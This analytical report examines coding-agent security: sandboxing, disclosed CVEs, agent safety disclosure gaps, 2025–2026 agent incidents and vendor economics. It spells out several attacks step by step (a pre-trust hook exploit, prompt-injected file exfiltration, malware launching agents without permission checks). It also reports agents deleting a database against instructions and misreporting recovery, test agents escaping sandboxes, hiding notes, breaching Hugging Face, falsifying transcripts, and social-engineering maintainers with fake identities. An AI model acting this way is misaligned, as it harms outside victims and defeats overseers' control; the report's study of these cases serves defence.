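Whose computer is at risk and whether the company believes it can leave the decision to the user seem to explain which products got isolation first. When code runs on the seller's servers, the seller has to protect its own systems and keep customers apart, whatever it thinks about agents. The original Claude Code ran on users' machines, and its users were experts, so neither reason for isolation applied. Three products from one company are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the same engineers,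 with much the same tools, could ship isolation at launch when they thought the product needed it.

A product can also lose some of its isolation after launch. Anthropic found that any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, so it moved the part that runs the model out of the machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved out locally installed MCP servers (the programs that connect an agent to a tool), because they were hard to audit in the machine and some needed to reach other programs on the computer. Anthropic judges that the first change reduced security only minimally, since the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. It now relies on administrators to decide which local MCP servers to allow.

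Many companies run monitoring software on every computer, and customers objected that it couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine, a problem the designers had missed. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### MCP and authorisation

The gap was shorter for MCP. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without a standard method of authorisation, meaning a way for a remote tool to establish whom an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. The specification's 26 March 2025 revision added one four months later, but tool providers could leave it out and still comply.

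Four months is quick for a protocol, but products adopted MCP quickly too. By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of their 30 products, including 12 of the 13 aimed at businesses. A revised specification also protects nobody until the people who run the tools adopt it, and the revision date doesn't show when they did.

### What kinds of flaws turn up

A disclosed software flaw usually gets an identifying number and an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue run by NIST. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 to 8.9 rated high. Rashidi checked four entries for flaws that affect coding agents or the software they depend on.

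| Entry | Product | What an attacker could do | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21626 | runc, which runs containers | Escape from a container to the host's files | Not given by Rashidi | Not given by Rashidi |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 | Inject commands | 7.8 | 17.14.12 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | Run a project's code before the user trusts it | 8.8 | 1.0.111 |
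| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | Extract data, including API keys, before the user trusts the project | 7.5 | 2.0.65 |

The runc flaw is older than most agent products. It matters here because many agent sandboxes are built on containers and inherit their weaknesses.

Both Claude Code entries concern the few moments between opening a project and deciding whether to trust it. Anthropic describes three reports of this kind. In the most direct case, the attack worked like this:

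1. The attacker adds a settings file to a code repository. The file defines a hook, which is a command that runs automatically at a certain point.
2. A developer downloads the repository to review a proposed change, and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the project's settings as it starts up, and the hook runs.
4. Claude Code then asks the developer whether to trust the folder.

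The attack doesn't depend on fooling a model, so training against prompt injection can't help. The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake in the harness: a sound check is in the wrong place. In all three cases, Anthropic fixed it by not reading the project's settings until the user had answered the question.

The flaw in Cowork was different, because every component worked as its designers intended. The virtual machine allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher put a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

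Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The isolation software from outside suppliers had held, but the filter Anthropic had written itself failed. Customers therefore cannot judge from a well-known sandbox in the product description how well the seller has written the code around it.

### How long the fixes took

These records don't show how long it took to fix a flaw after it was reported. The database entries, as Rashidi summarises them, identify the fixed versions, so customers can see what to install but not how long they were exposed. Anthropic gives only the period in which the reports about Claude Code arrived. To calculate a patch time, a customer would need the dates of the report and the fixed release, and would then have to add the time its own staff took to update.

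It may be more useful to ask how long a whole class of flaw survives. Anthropic (2026) lists every change to Claude Code, and entries from the autumn of 2026 still address cases where the product could act before confirming the user's trust. On 30 October, the company changed a code review command to check whether the user trusts the project before running git, the program that manages versions of the code. On 6 November, it stopped any additional folder from registering plugin sources until the user had accepted a trust prompt for that folder.

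These may be precautions rather than fixes for exploitable flaws, but they came more than a year after the first reports. A single release can fix one instance of the mistake, but looking for others means checking every feature that reads a file at startup, and the product keeps gaining features.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

The number of disclosed flaws in coding agents is bound to rise for a while even if the products improve, because there are now more products, each has been in use longer, and more people are paid to attack them.

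The Zero Day Initiative added a category for coding agents to the 2026 Berlin event of Pwn2Own, its hacking contest with cash prizes. The targets included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Rashidi, an entry had to exploit the agent in ordinary use, through content the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository. Talking a model into saying something forbidden didn't count, and neither did attacks on an agent whose permission checks the user had turned off. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three products. One team won $40,000 for a single flaw in how Codex handled control characters in its input, and two entries succeeded against Cursor.

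Those flaws existed before the contest, and demonstrating them allowed the products' makers to repair them. A product with no disclosed flaws may be secure, or it may not have attracted skilled attackers yet.

The overlap between different people's discoveries is more informative than the number of discoveries. Several entries against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that someone had already reported to the maker. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and testers can estimate the number of flaws in a product the same way. Suppose a company knows of 10 flaws, and contestants independently find 5, of which 4 are already on the company's list. This suggests that the company knows of roughly four-fifths of the flaws, so the product has about 10 × 5 ÷ 4, or 12 to 13. If only one of the five had been on the list, the estimate would be 50.

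The method assumes that the two groups search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds in security research, where people read each other's work and find the easy flaws first, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Still, frequent duplicates are some evidence that few flaws remain of the kinds people currently know how to look for.

New tools around the agents also introduce security flaws. *AI Coding Tools Need Built-In Security for Agentic Development Era* (Muncaster, 2026) mentions a critical flaw from May 2026 in a server belonging to Cline, another coding agent. The flaw could have let attackers silently take over AI coding tools. The article reports a talk by a company that sells security for such tools and therefore has an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

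### What companies disclose

A few well-known products can't represent the market. The AI Agent Index is the broadest public attempt to cover it. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, handle general tasks and be used without programming skills. Each product also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The Index excludes products that only write code, such as Cursor, but includes Codex, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

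The researchers recorded 45 fields of information for each of 30 products, 1,350 in all, using only what was public by 31 December 2025. They read documentation and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how any agent behaved. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% of the companies responded, and they gave substantive comments on only four products.

The search found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields across all subjects. It failed far more often on the eight safety fields for each product, leaving 135 of 240 empty.

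| Type of product | Products | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools, including Claude Code and Codex | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% |

Individual companies differed even more than the types did. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the products from Manus and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI each had information in one.

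Of the 30 products, 18 had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting flaws, the most common safety measure. Only nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and most of those were developer tools or browser agents. Staufer and colleagues found outside safety testing for three products: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, although nine products had published scores on tests of ability.

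Staufer and colleagues credit four products, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, with a system card that covers the agent and not just the model inside it. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The count is generous, because the evidence for Claude Code is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Opus 4.5, and elsewhere the same paper names only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini as having a dedicated card. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that 13 of the 30 products operate at the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those 13 had no published safety evaluation of the agent.

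### Browser agents and workflow agents

Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, combines high autonomy with little disclosure. Once the user has given it a task, the user cannot step in. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no documented sandbox. Security researchers found several ways to attack it in 2025, including web pages whose text the agent could treat as commands. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection, but not results showing how well Comet resisted it.

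ChatGPT Agent also acts on websites, but its disclosures look quite different. It runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying. OpenAI tested it for misuse, errors and dangerous abilities, and published the results.

Workflow agents have the largest share of empty fields, partly because their makers sell the tools and leave customers to build the agents. HubSpot's Breeze is typical. A business fills in a template, and the agent can then run by itself whenever a record changes. Actions need approval by default, but the business can turn that off. HubSpot disclosed that it had paid an outside firm to try to break in, but it didn't publish the method or the results. Most of what the agent can access is the business's own HubSpot data, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

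Seven of the 13 workflow products had instructions for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or other containment. The makers of these products tend to treat safety as a matter of data protection and compliance certificates. A certificate may show that a company secures its servers properly without showing whether an agent that reads incoming email will follow instructions from a stranger.

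Microsoft Copilot Studio belongs to this group. Staufer and colleagues list it among six products whose agents can start in response to an event and finish the task without human involvement, and among eight with known incidents or reported security concerns. Even if the customer configures such an agent carefully, nobody may be watching when it first receives a hostile email.

### What an empty field means

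An empty field doesn't prove that a product lacks security. The annotators wrote "None found" when a search turned up nothing and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. A company may test its agent thoroughly but show the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Products documented in languages other than English and Mandarin may also look less secure than they are. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, so a blank there could mean that none have occurred.

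A filled-in field doesn't prove much either. Claude Code's sandbox counts as documented sandboxing, but it is optional and protects only users who turn it on. The product with the most complete entry also has two high-severity flaws in Rashidi's list. Inviting outside reports makes an entry more complete and also adds flaws to the list.

The Index does give a good measure of what buyers could find out. At the end of 2025, a business could not have compared these 30 products from public information, and would have had to ask each company or run its own tests.

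### Compared with the year before

In the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) recorded 33 fields for each of 67 systems available by the end of 2024. They found a safety policy for 13 systems (19%), internal safety evaluations for five (7%) and external ones for six (9%). In the 2025 edition, 15 of 30 products (50%) had a published safety framework, five (17%) had internal results and three (10%) had documented outside testing.

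The higher percentages in the 2025 edition don't establish progress, because the two editions covered different kinds of systems. The 2024 edition included 18 academic projects, while the 2025 edition selected for prominent products, mostly from large companies. Casper and colleagues had already noticed that most of the systems with formal safety testing came from a few companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Including more products from companies like those would raise the percentages even if no company had changed its practices. The questions also changed, and only nine fields stayed the same.

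The safest way to compare the two editions is a crude count. In both years, the researchers could find internal safety results for five agents, while the number of agents was growing quickly. About half of the 67 systems in the first edition had appeared in the second half of 2024, and 24 of the 30 products in the second edition were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

### Changes since the end of 2025

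No later edition has repeated the whole exercise, so changes since the cutoff can only be traced product by product. Claude Code has changed in both directions. The most important change made auto mode the default for new sessions on three of the paid plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a prompt to switch, and organisations that manage the setting were unaffected. Auto mode's classifier is therefore on by default for many users, but the sandbox remained optional.

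The notes in which Anthropic (2026) announced this change show security work and new features arriving together. In the same week, the company closed a gap that allowed part of a command to be hidden from the permission check, and another that allowed invisible characters to hide part of a command from the person approving it. It also let sandboxed programs use a credential without having access to it. The programs read a dummy value, and a proxy substitutes the real one in outgoing requests. But the same release let separate Claude sessions message each other, let companies run cloud sessions inside their own networks with access to internal services, and removed a limit of 200 subagents per session.

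An agent can gain access and capabilities after launch, and a security lag measured from the launch date doesn't account for this. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. The safeguards have improved since February 2025, but they also have to contain an agent that can do more.

Some of the autumn's changes loosened control. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a command or web request sent their account email address over the network. By 9 November it had narrowed the check to one specific kind of command so that other commands and scheduled jobs would no longer stop and wait. Claude Code now refuses that kind of command without asking. The same day, Anthropic allowed extensions that Claude writes for itself to switch on without asking in auto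 mode, even in organisations whose settings forbid commands outside the sandbox. Ten days earlier it had added a setting that stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside the project in every mode. That setting, too, has to be turned on by the user or an administrator.

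## What has gone wrong so far?

Anthropic's release notes show which security gaps the company closed, but not whether anyone was harmed because of them. The evidence of harm comes from incidents made public since the summer of 2025. In these incidents, agents used by customers mostly harmed the people and companies that chose to use them, while agents in training or testing mostly harmed strangers who had no reason to be watching for them.

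### Three cases from 2025

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software for its users. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data, which he later recovered. Lemkin described the incident publicly within days, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it and apologised. The agent had been working directly on the live database, and the ban on changes existed only in its instructions. Replit then separated development databases from live ones, which is a deterministic control.

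The same month, an outsider planted an instruction in Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor, telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon sent the altered version to customers and did not warn them until about a week later. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed an access token with excessive permissions in the project's build system. A syntax error, rather than a safeguard, kept the planted code from running, and Amazon reported no damage to customers.

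Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published versions of it containing malware on npm, the registry from which developers install such packages. The malware searched each computer for passwords and keys and posted them in public repositories under the victim's account. If a coding agent such as Claude Code was installed, the malware also started it with its permission checks switched off and told it to look for files worth stealing. Users reported the attack within hours and npm removed the packages the same night, but the attackers had already collected more than 2,000 credentials. Nx's maintainers traced the break-in to a flaw in their automated publishing process. The coding agents also had a weakness, since any program on the computer could start them without their permission checks.

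### Products in 2026

An agent deleted another database in April 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a Cursor agent wiped a company's data in nine seconds and then apologised. The article wrongly names Anthropic as Cursor's operator, so it isn't a strong source for the details. If the nine-second figure is right, nobody could have intervened once the deletion had started, and only a limit on the agent's access would have helped.

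Other agents have exposed or read data without deleting it. In March an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours to employees who weren't allowed to see it, according to Claw Times, which cites The Information and The Guardian. In November Meta had trouble with its assistant, Muse. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters review of more than 24 internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unprompted. One employee learned that Muse had read a private Signal message when Muse reminded them to answer it. Meta called these isolated incidents. Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its app, which its president called an incomplete fix.

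The best documented case of an outsider breaking into an agent product did no harm because the intruders were researchers. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes how the security company Hacktron began attacking the software behind OpenAI's community forum on 23 July. With Claude's help, the researchers got into the forum's server and found users' sign-in tokens, including some belonging to OpenAI employees. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT. One employee's ChatGPT account was connected to OpenAI's private code, so the researchers could ask the chatbot to read files and propose a change. They stopped there and told the companies. The forum's maker fixed its flaw on 25 July, the day it learned of the problem, and OpenAI narrowed what the tokens could do. The researchers didn't have to fool the model, because a forum login carried far more access than a forum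 needs, which is a failure of least privilege.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and no one had told them to break in. OpenAI was running the test without the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

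The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through a shared internal service. OpenAI's technical report shows that problems with this service began two months before the break-in.

1. On 8 May an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to get online through the package service and failed.
2. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and agents that should have been isolated were leaving each other notes on the service. An internal team saw some of this.
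3. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
4. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.
5. From 8 July agents found a new way to exchange notes, and a further flaw let them back onto the internet.
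6. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face, using credentials that its users had left exposed in public and flaws in its own systems.

They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read some private datasets.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. METR concludes that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early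 coverage, including an article by Fortune, reported that they were looking for the answers. The agents could already produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have cheated without leaving the test.

Hugging Face found the break-in without OpenAI's help, early in the week of 13 July according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents had broken in. On 20 July, OpenAI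 connected the alert to the break-in and told Hugging Face.

### What the companies found when they looked back

OpenAI then began a review of its agents' past activity, which covers roughly 50 petabytes of data according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports. Four of them were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. One was Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme and whose portal OpenAI's agents had targeted in June. The Australians waited 84 days for notice, by the count of Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

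OpenAI also publishes a list of incidents, which had reached 19 by mid-October according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). OpenAI had just added four from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one, a model whose task called for public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and paid for something with it, reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned the money.

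The check on the agents' work was weak. One model bypassed a block on a government website and took hospital data covering 24 years. A second model graded the answers, marked some correct and didn't consistently flag how the first had obtained them. If a grader rewards answers obtained this way during training, the model may learn to repeat the behavior.

Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that misconfigured tests going back to April were responsible, and that a malicious package published by Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, because the AI agent Anthropic used for it overlooked a set of transcripts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Staff found those transcripts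 in August while assembling material for METR.

Google and Meta had incidents in tests run by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking ability. Google's agents made an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and Parnes puts the time to notice at about four months. When an outside company runs the tests, news of an incident has to pass through one more company before it reaches the victim. What is publicly known about OpenAI's agents "dwarfs" the incidents at the other companies, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, though OpenAI has also published more.

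### Tests outside the AI companies

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with full internet access and some safeguards deliberately switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that investigators found no harm.

The worst incident came from an agent running Claude Mythos 5. It mistook a small open-source project for a way into its target, offered the project malicious code, and created a second false identity to argue for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) credits a 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, with warning the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and at one point he began to doubt his own conclusion. A security executive quoted in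 SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* had earlier credited an alert AISI researcher instead. The later account, which credits Demir, is more detailed. If it is right, the attack failed because a stranger had the spare time to intervene.

In October an independent researcher's agent took customer data from WorkOS, which sells tools to software developers. The researcher was testing ARTEX, an open-source program for automated hacking. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) quotes WorkOS as saying that the agent "escaped its isolated testing environment". How it escaped is not public. Weak security at WorkOS then made the agent's access easy. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* lists an internal application open to the internet, a guessable developer credential, no limit on the number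 of requests, and late detection. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, five days after the first access, when the bulk download had already finished. The researcher came forward and reported deleting the data. Rules written for the laboratories of large AI companies wouldn't have applied to this test.

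### How long discovery and notice took

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice or public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Notice on 20 July |
| Services Australia | June | — | Notice after 84 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, September | Public report in October |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, by late July | Public report on 30 July |
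| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | Public report by September |
| Google's case | — | — | Notice after about four months |
| AISI and the open-source project | 25–28 July | The student, during the attack | Public report on 4 August |
| WorkOS | From 25 October | WorkOS, 30 October | Researcher's role confirmed on 6 November |

Victims or bystanders made the fastest discoveries. The companies running the agents usually took weeks or months, and where both dates are known, more of the delay came before discovery than after it. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it took a day to tell Hugging Face. Requiring prompt notice would therefore shorten only part of the delay, unless companies also had to monitor their tests as they ran. Product failures tend to be discovered sooner because customers notice damage such as a missing database themselves.

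### Counting the cases

There is no complete count of cases disclosed up to December 2026. Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, comes closest with roughly 30 disclosed accounts and perhaps more than 80, about half of them reaching outsiders. The lower figure is plausible, since OpenAI's 19 cases, Anthropic's four, and at least one each from Google, Meta, AISI and WorkOS add up to at least 27. The higher figure is harder to check because it depends on how one divides up the events.

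Other counts use different definitions. Manifold Security, which also sells products in this field, keeps a ledger of harmful agent actions that the operator didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes the ledger. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts damage with no attacker involved and, according to mrdecentralize, draws on 7,200 public reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for posts by people whose AI systems seemed to scheme against them. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises the think tank's findings.

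| Count | Cases | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own list | 19 | January to 6 October 2026 |
| Parnes | About 30, perhaps over 80 | To December 2026 |
| Manifold | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 |
| Cyera | 188 | September 2023 to May 2026 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 698 | October 2025 to March 2026 |

Adding these together would count some events several times. Such lists also include entries that are not events. For example, Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, another vendor's register, includes a personal assistant called Moltbot because its insecure settings could have let attackers in.

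### Which of these were major incidents?

A major incident is one in which an agent causes serious or widespread harm to people or organisations outside the company that runs it. The Hugging Face break-in meets that definition because an outside organisation lost control of part of its production systems, along with credentials and private code. About a dozen states, including California, have since sued OpenAI over its safety measures. But the case isn't clear-cut. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said at the time that the damage appeared limited. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", which implies that worse could follow. The break-in would not count as major under a stricter definition that required lasting injury or large financial loss.

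The WorkOS case falls just short because, although the agent took names, phone numbers and summaries of sales conversations that could help a fraudster, there is no sign that anyone misused them. From what is known, Anthropic's cases also fall short, although 15 systems ran the malicious package. OpenAI's activity across more than 100 organisations was certainly widespread, but some of it was no worse than spam. Whether it amounts to widespread harm depends on the results of the rest of the review.

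None of the product cases clearly qualifies. Replit and Cursor each harmed one customer, and the instruction planted in Amazon Q never ran. The Nx attack comes closest because the theft was serious and widespread, but the malware could steal credentials without an agent.

The list of incidents would be longer if it included crimes committed with agents. According to Help Net Security, the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a campaign against more than 200 organisations in 11 days and confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). If a criminal ran that agent, the case has little bearing on how well companies secure the agents they sell.

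### What the public record leaves out

Most of what is known comes from the companies, but outsiders keep finding more. Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public data and reported 55 more websites that OpenAI's agents had probed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). Reuters identified ten websites that the agents had used as message boards. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Official US guidance followed in October, but it is voluntary.

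Published accounts also tend to lack detail. In Manifold's ledger, only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Even METR's investigation was limited, because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, and METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. METR wants later investigations to examine whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave, The Decoder reports.

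The known incidents can look reassuring because they exclude the ones nobody noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists no agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list. But an agent that had succeeded in hiding its actions wouldn't be on the list. METR did find that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts.

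There is also no public figure for how many agents are running or how many tasks they complete. Reports of scheming in the posts on X rose 4.9-fold in six months, but wider use alone could raise both these reports and the number of disclosed flaws. Without those totals, the counts can't show whether an agent sold in 2026 was safer than one sold in 2025.

### What test failures say about products

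AISI's 10 runs out of 122 (about 8%) shouldn't be read as a failure rate for products, because AISI had deliberately removed safeguards and opened internet access. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and the model behind most of the damage had been trained for persistence. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That may be true, but METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

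Still, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and is on sale. Its customers rely on classifiers, permissions and monitoring to contain a model that can break into a company when those safeguards are absent. Companies also often let coding agents install packages through an internal service much like OpenAI's, and that service can become a way out of the sandbox, just as an approved address did in Cowork.

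Commercial agents have shown some of the same persistence when blocked. NewCore, an agent security company, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. The owner of one bot had warned it four times against acting unprompted, but the following morning it went through all its past app connections and tried to get back in. None of those attempts worked.

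## In theory, does competition reduce or increase spending on safeguards?

In economic models, whether competition increases or reduces spending on safeguards depends largely on whether the harm falls on a company's own customers. After Replit's agent deleted his database, Jason Lemkin could have taken his business elsewhere. Hugging Face couldn't punish OpenAI that way, because the agents that broke into its systems weren't a product it had bought. The effect also depends on whether buyers can tell a secure product from an insecure one, and how much a company gains by being first.

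### Why vendors may spend too little

A vendor that cares only about profit compares the cost of a safeguard with the losses it would suffer from a breach, such as refunds, lawsuits and cancelled contracts. It ignores harm that falls on anyone else, which economists call an externality. Competition doesn't create this problem, since a monopolist that cares only about profit would ignore that harm too. But a monopolist can choose to give up some profit to protect people who aren't its customers, while a vendor with rivals may lose sales if it raises its prices to do so.

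Agents in training or testing have mostly harmed third parties, so the externality should weaken spending on secure testing more than spending on secure products. But products can also harm third parties. If a coding agent leaks the key to a shop's database, the shop may switch vendors, but it is the shop's customers whose data is exposed.

Buyers can also fail to reward security because they can't see it. George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, and the security engineer Ross Anderson applied it to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose half the agents on the market are secure and worth 100 to a buyer, and the rest are worth 60. A secure agent costs 85 to supply. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 80, so the secure vendor loses at least 5 on every sale. It drops its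 safeguards or leaves the market, and the price falls to 60. This happens even though buyers would have paid 90 for an agent they knew to be secure.

The market for agents looked a lot like this at the end of 2025, when much of the safety information buyers would need wasn't public. Vendors can describe a product as secure whether or not it is.

A vendor can gain more from being first than from being secure. Once a company has connected an agent to its accounts and trained its staff to use it, switching is a nuisance, so an early vendor keeps many of its customers even if a better product appears later. Outside developers also tend to write extensions for the product with the most users. Anderson argued that in software markets of this kind it is rational to ship early and add security later. A safeguard that delays the launch by three months therefore costs the vendor more than three months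 of sales, because some customers who buy a rival product during the delay never switch.

### When competition raises security

If buyers can see which product is safer and can switch to it, a vendor can take customers from its rivals by improving security. It may then spend more on security than it would as a monopolist, whose customers have no other vendor to switch to.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A bank with its own security team can test an agent by attacking it before buying, but a small shop can't. Switching should be easier where products share a protocol such as MCP, because a customer can keep its connected tools when it changes agents. If buyers compare only the model's score against known prompt injections, vendors have a reason to improve that score and neglect the sandbox, which may matter more to the customer.

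### Two vendors and one safeguard

An invented example shows how these forces interact. Two vendors sell similar coding agents, and each can add a safeguard that costs 10 a year and cuts its expected losses by 12. But the safeguard interrupts some jobs, so a vendor that adopts it alone loses 5 in sales to its rival.

| Situation | Both adopt | One adopts alone | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
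| Buyers can't see the safeguard | 2 each | Adopter −3, rival +5 | 0 each |
| Buyers see it and shift 4 of sales to the vendor that has it | 2 each | Adopter +6, rival −4 | 0 each |
| Buyers can't see it, and most of the saving goes to outsiders | −4 each | Adopter −9, rival +5 | 0 each |

When buyers can't see the safeguard, both vendors would be better off if both adopted it, but neither does. If its rival adopts the safeguard, a vendor earns 5 without it and only 2 with it. If the rival doesn't, the vendor earns 0 without it and loses 3 with it. Not adopting is better by 3 in both cases, so an agreement to adopt lasts only if a vendor that breaks it loses more than 3, for example through a fine, a lost contract or expulsion from a certification scheme.

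When buyers see the safeguard and favour the vendor that has it, each vendor adopts it without any agreement. The second row assumes that the gain of 4 replaces the loss of 5. If the interruptions still drove away 5 in sales and the safeguard won back 4, the net loss of 1 would be less than the 2 that the safeguard saves, so both vendors would still adopt it.

In the last row, the safeguard saves its vendor only 6 and saves outsiders 24. Each safeguard prevents 30 in losses at a cost of 10, so society gains far more from it than in the other cases. But each vendor loses 4 even if both adopt, so an industry body that represents them has no reason to write this standard. Better information for buyers won't help much either, because the buyers aren't the ones harmed.

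A law could change the result by making vendors pay for part of the outside harm. If each vendor had to pay for more than 4 of the 24, vendors would profit from adopting together, so the industry would have a reason to agree on a standard. If each had to pay for more than 9, it would adopt on its own. The lawsuits by about a dozen states against OpenAI could have some of this effect.

The loss of 5 in sales isn't inevitable either. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts, and a safeguard that makes a product more pleasant to use may win customers who never think about security. The economics is much less favourable for designs such as CaMeL, which made agents less useful in tests.

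### Models of the product market
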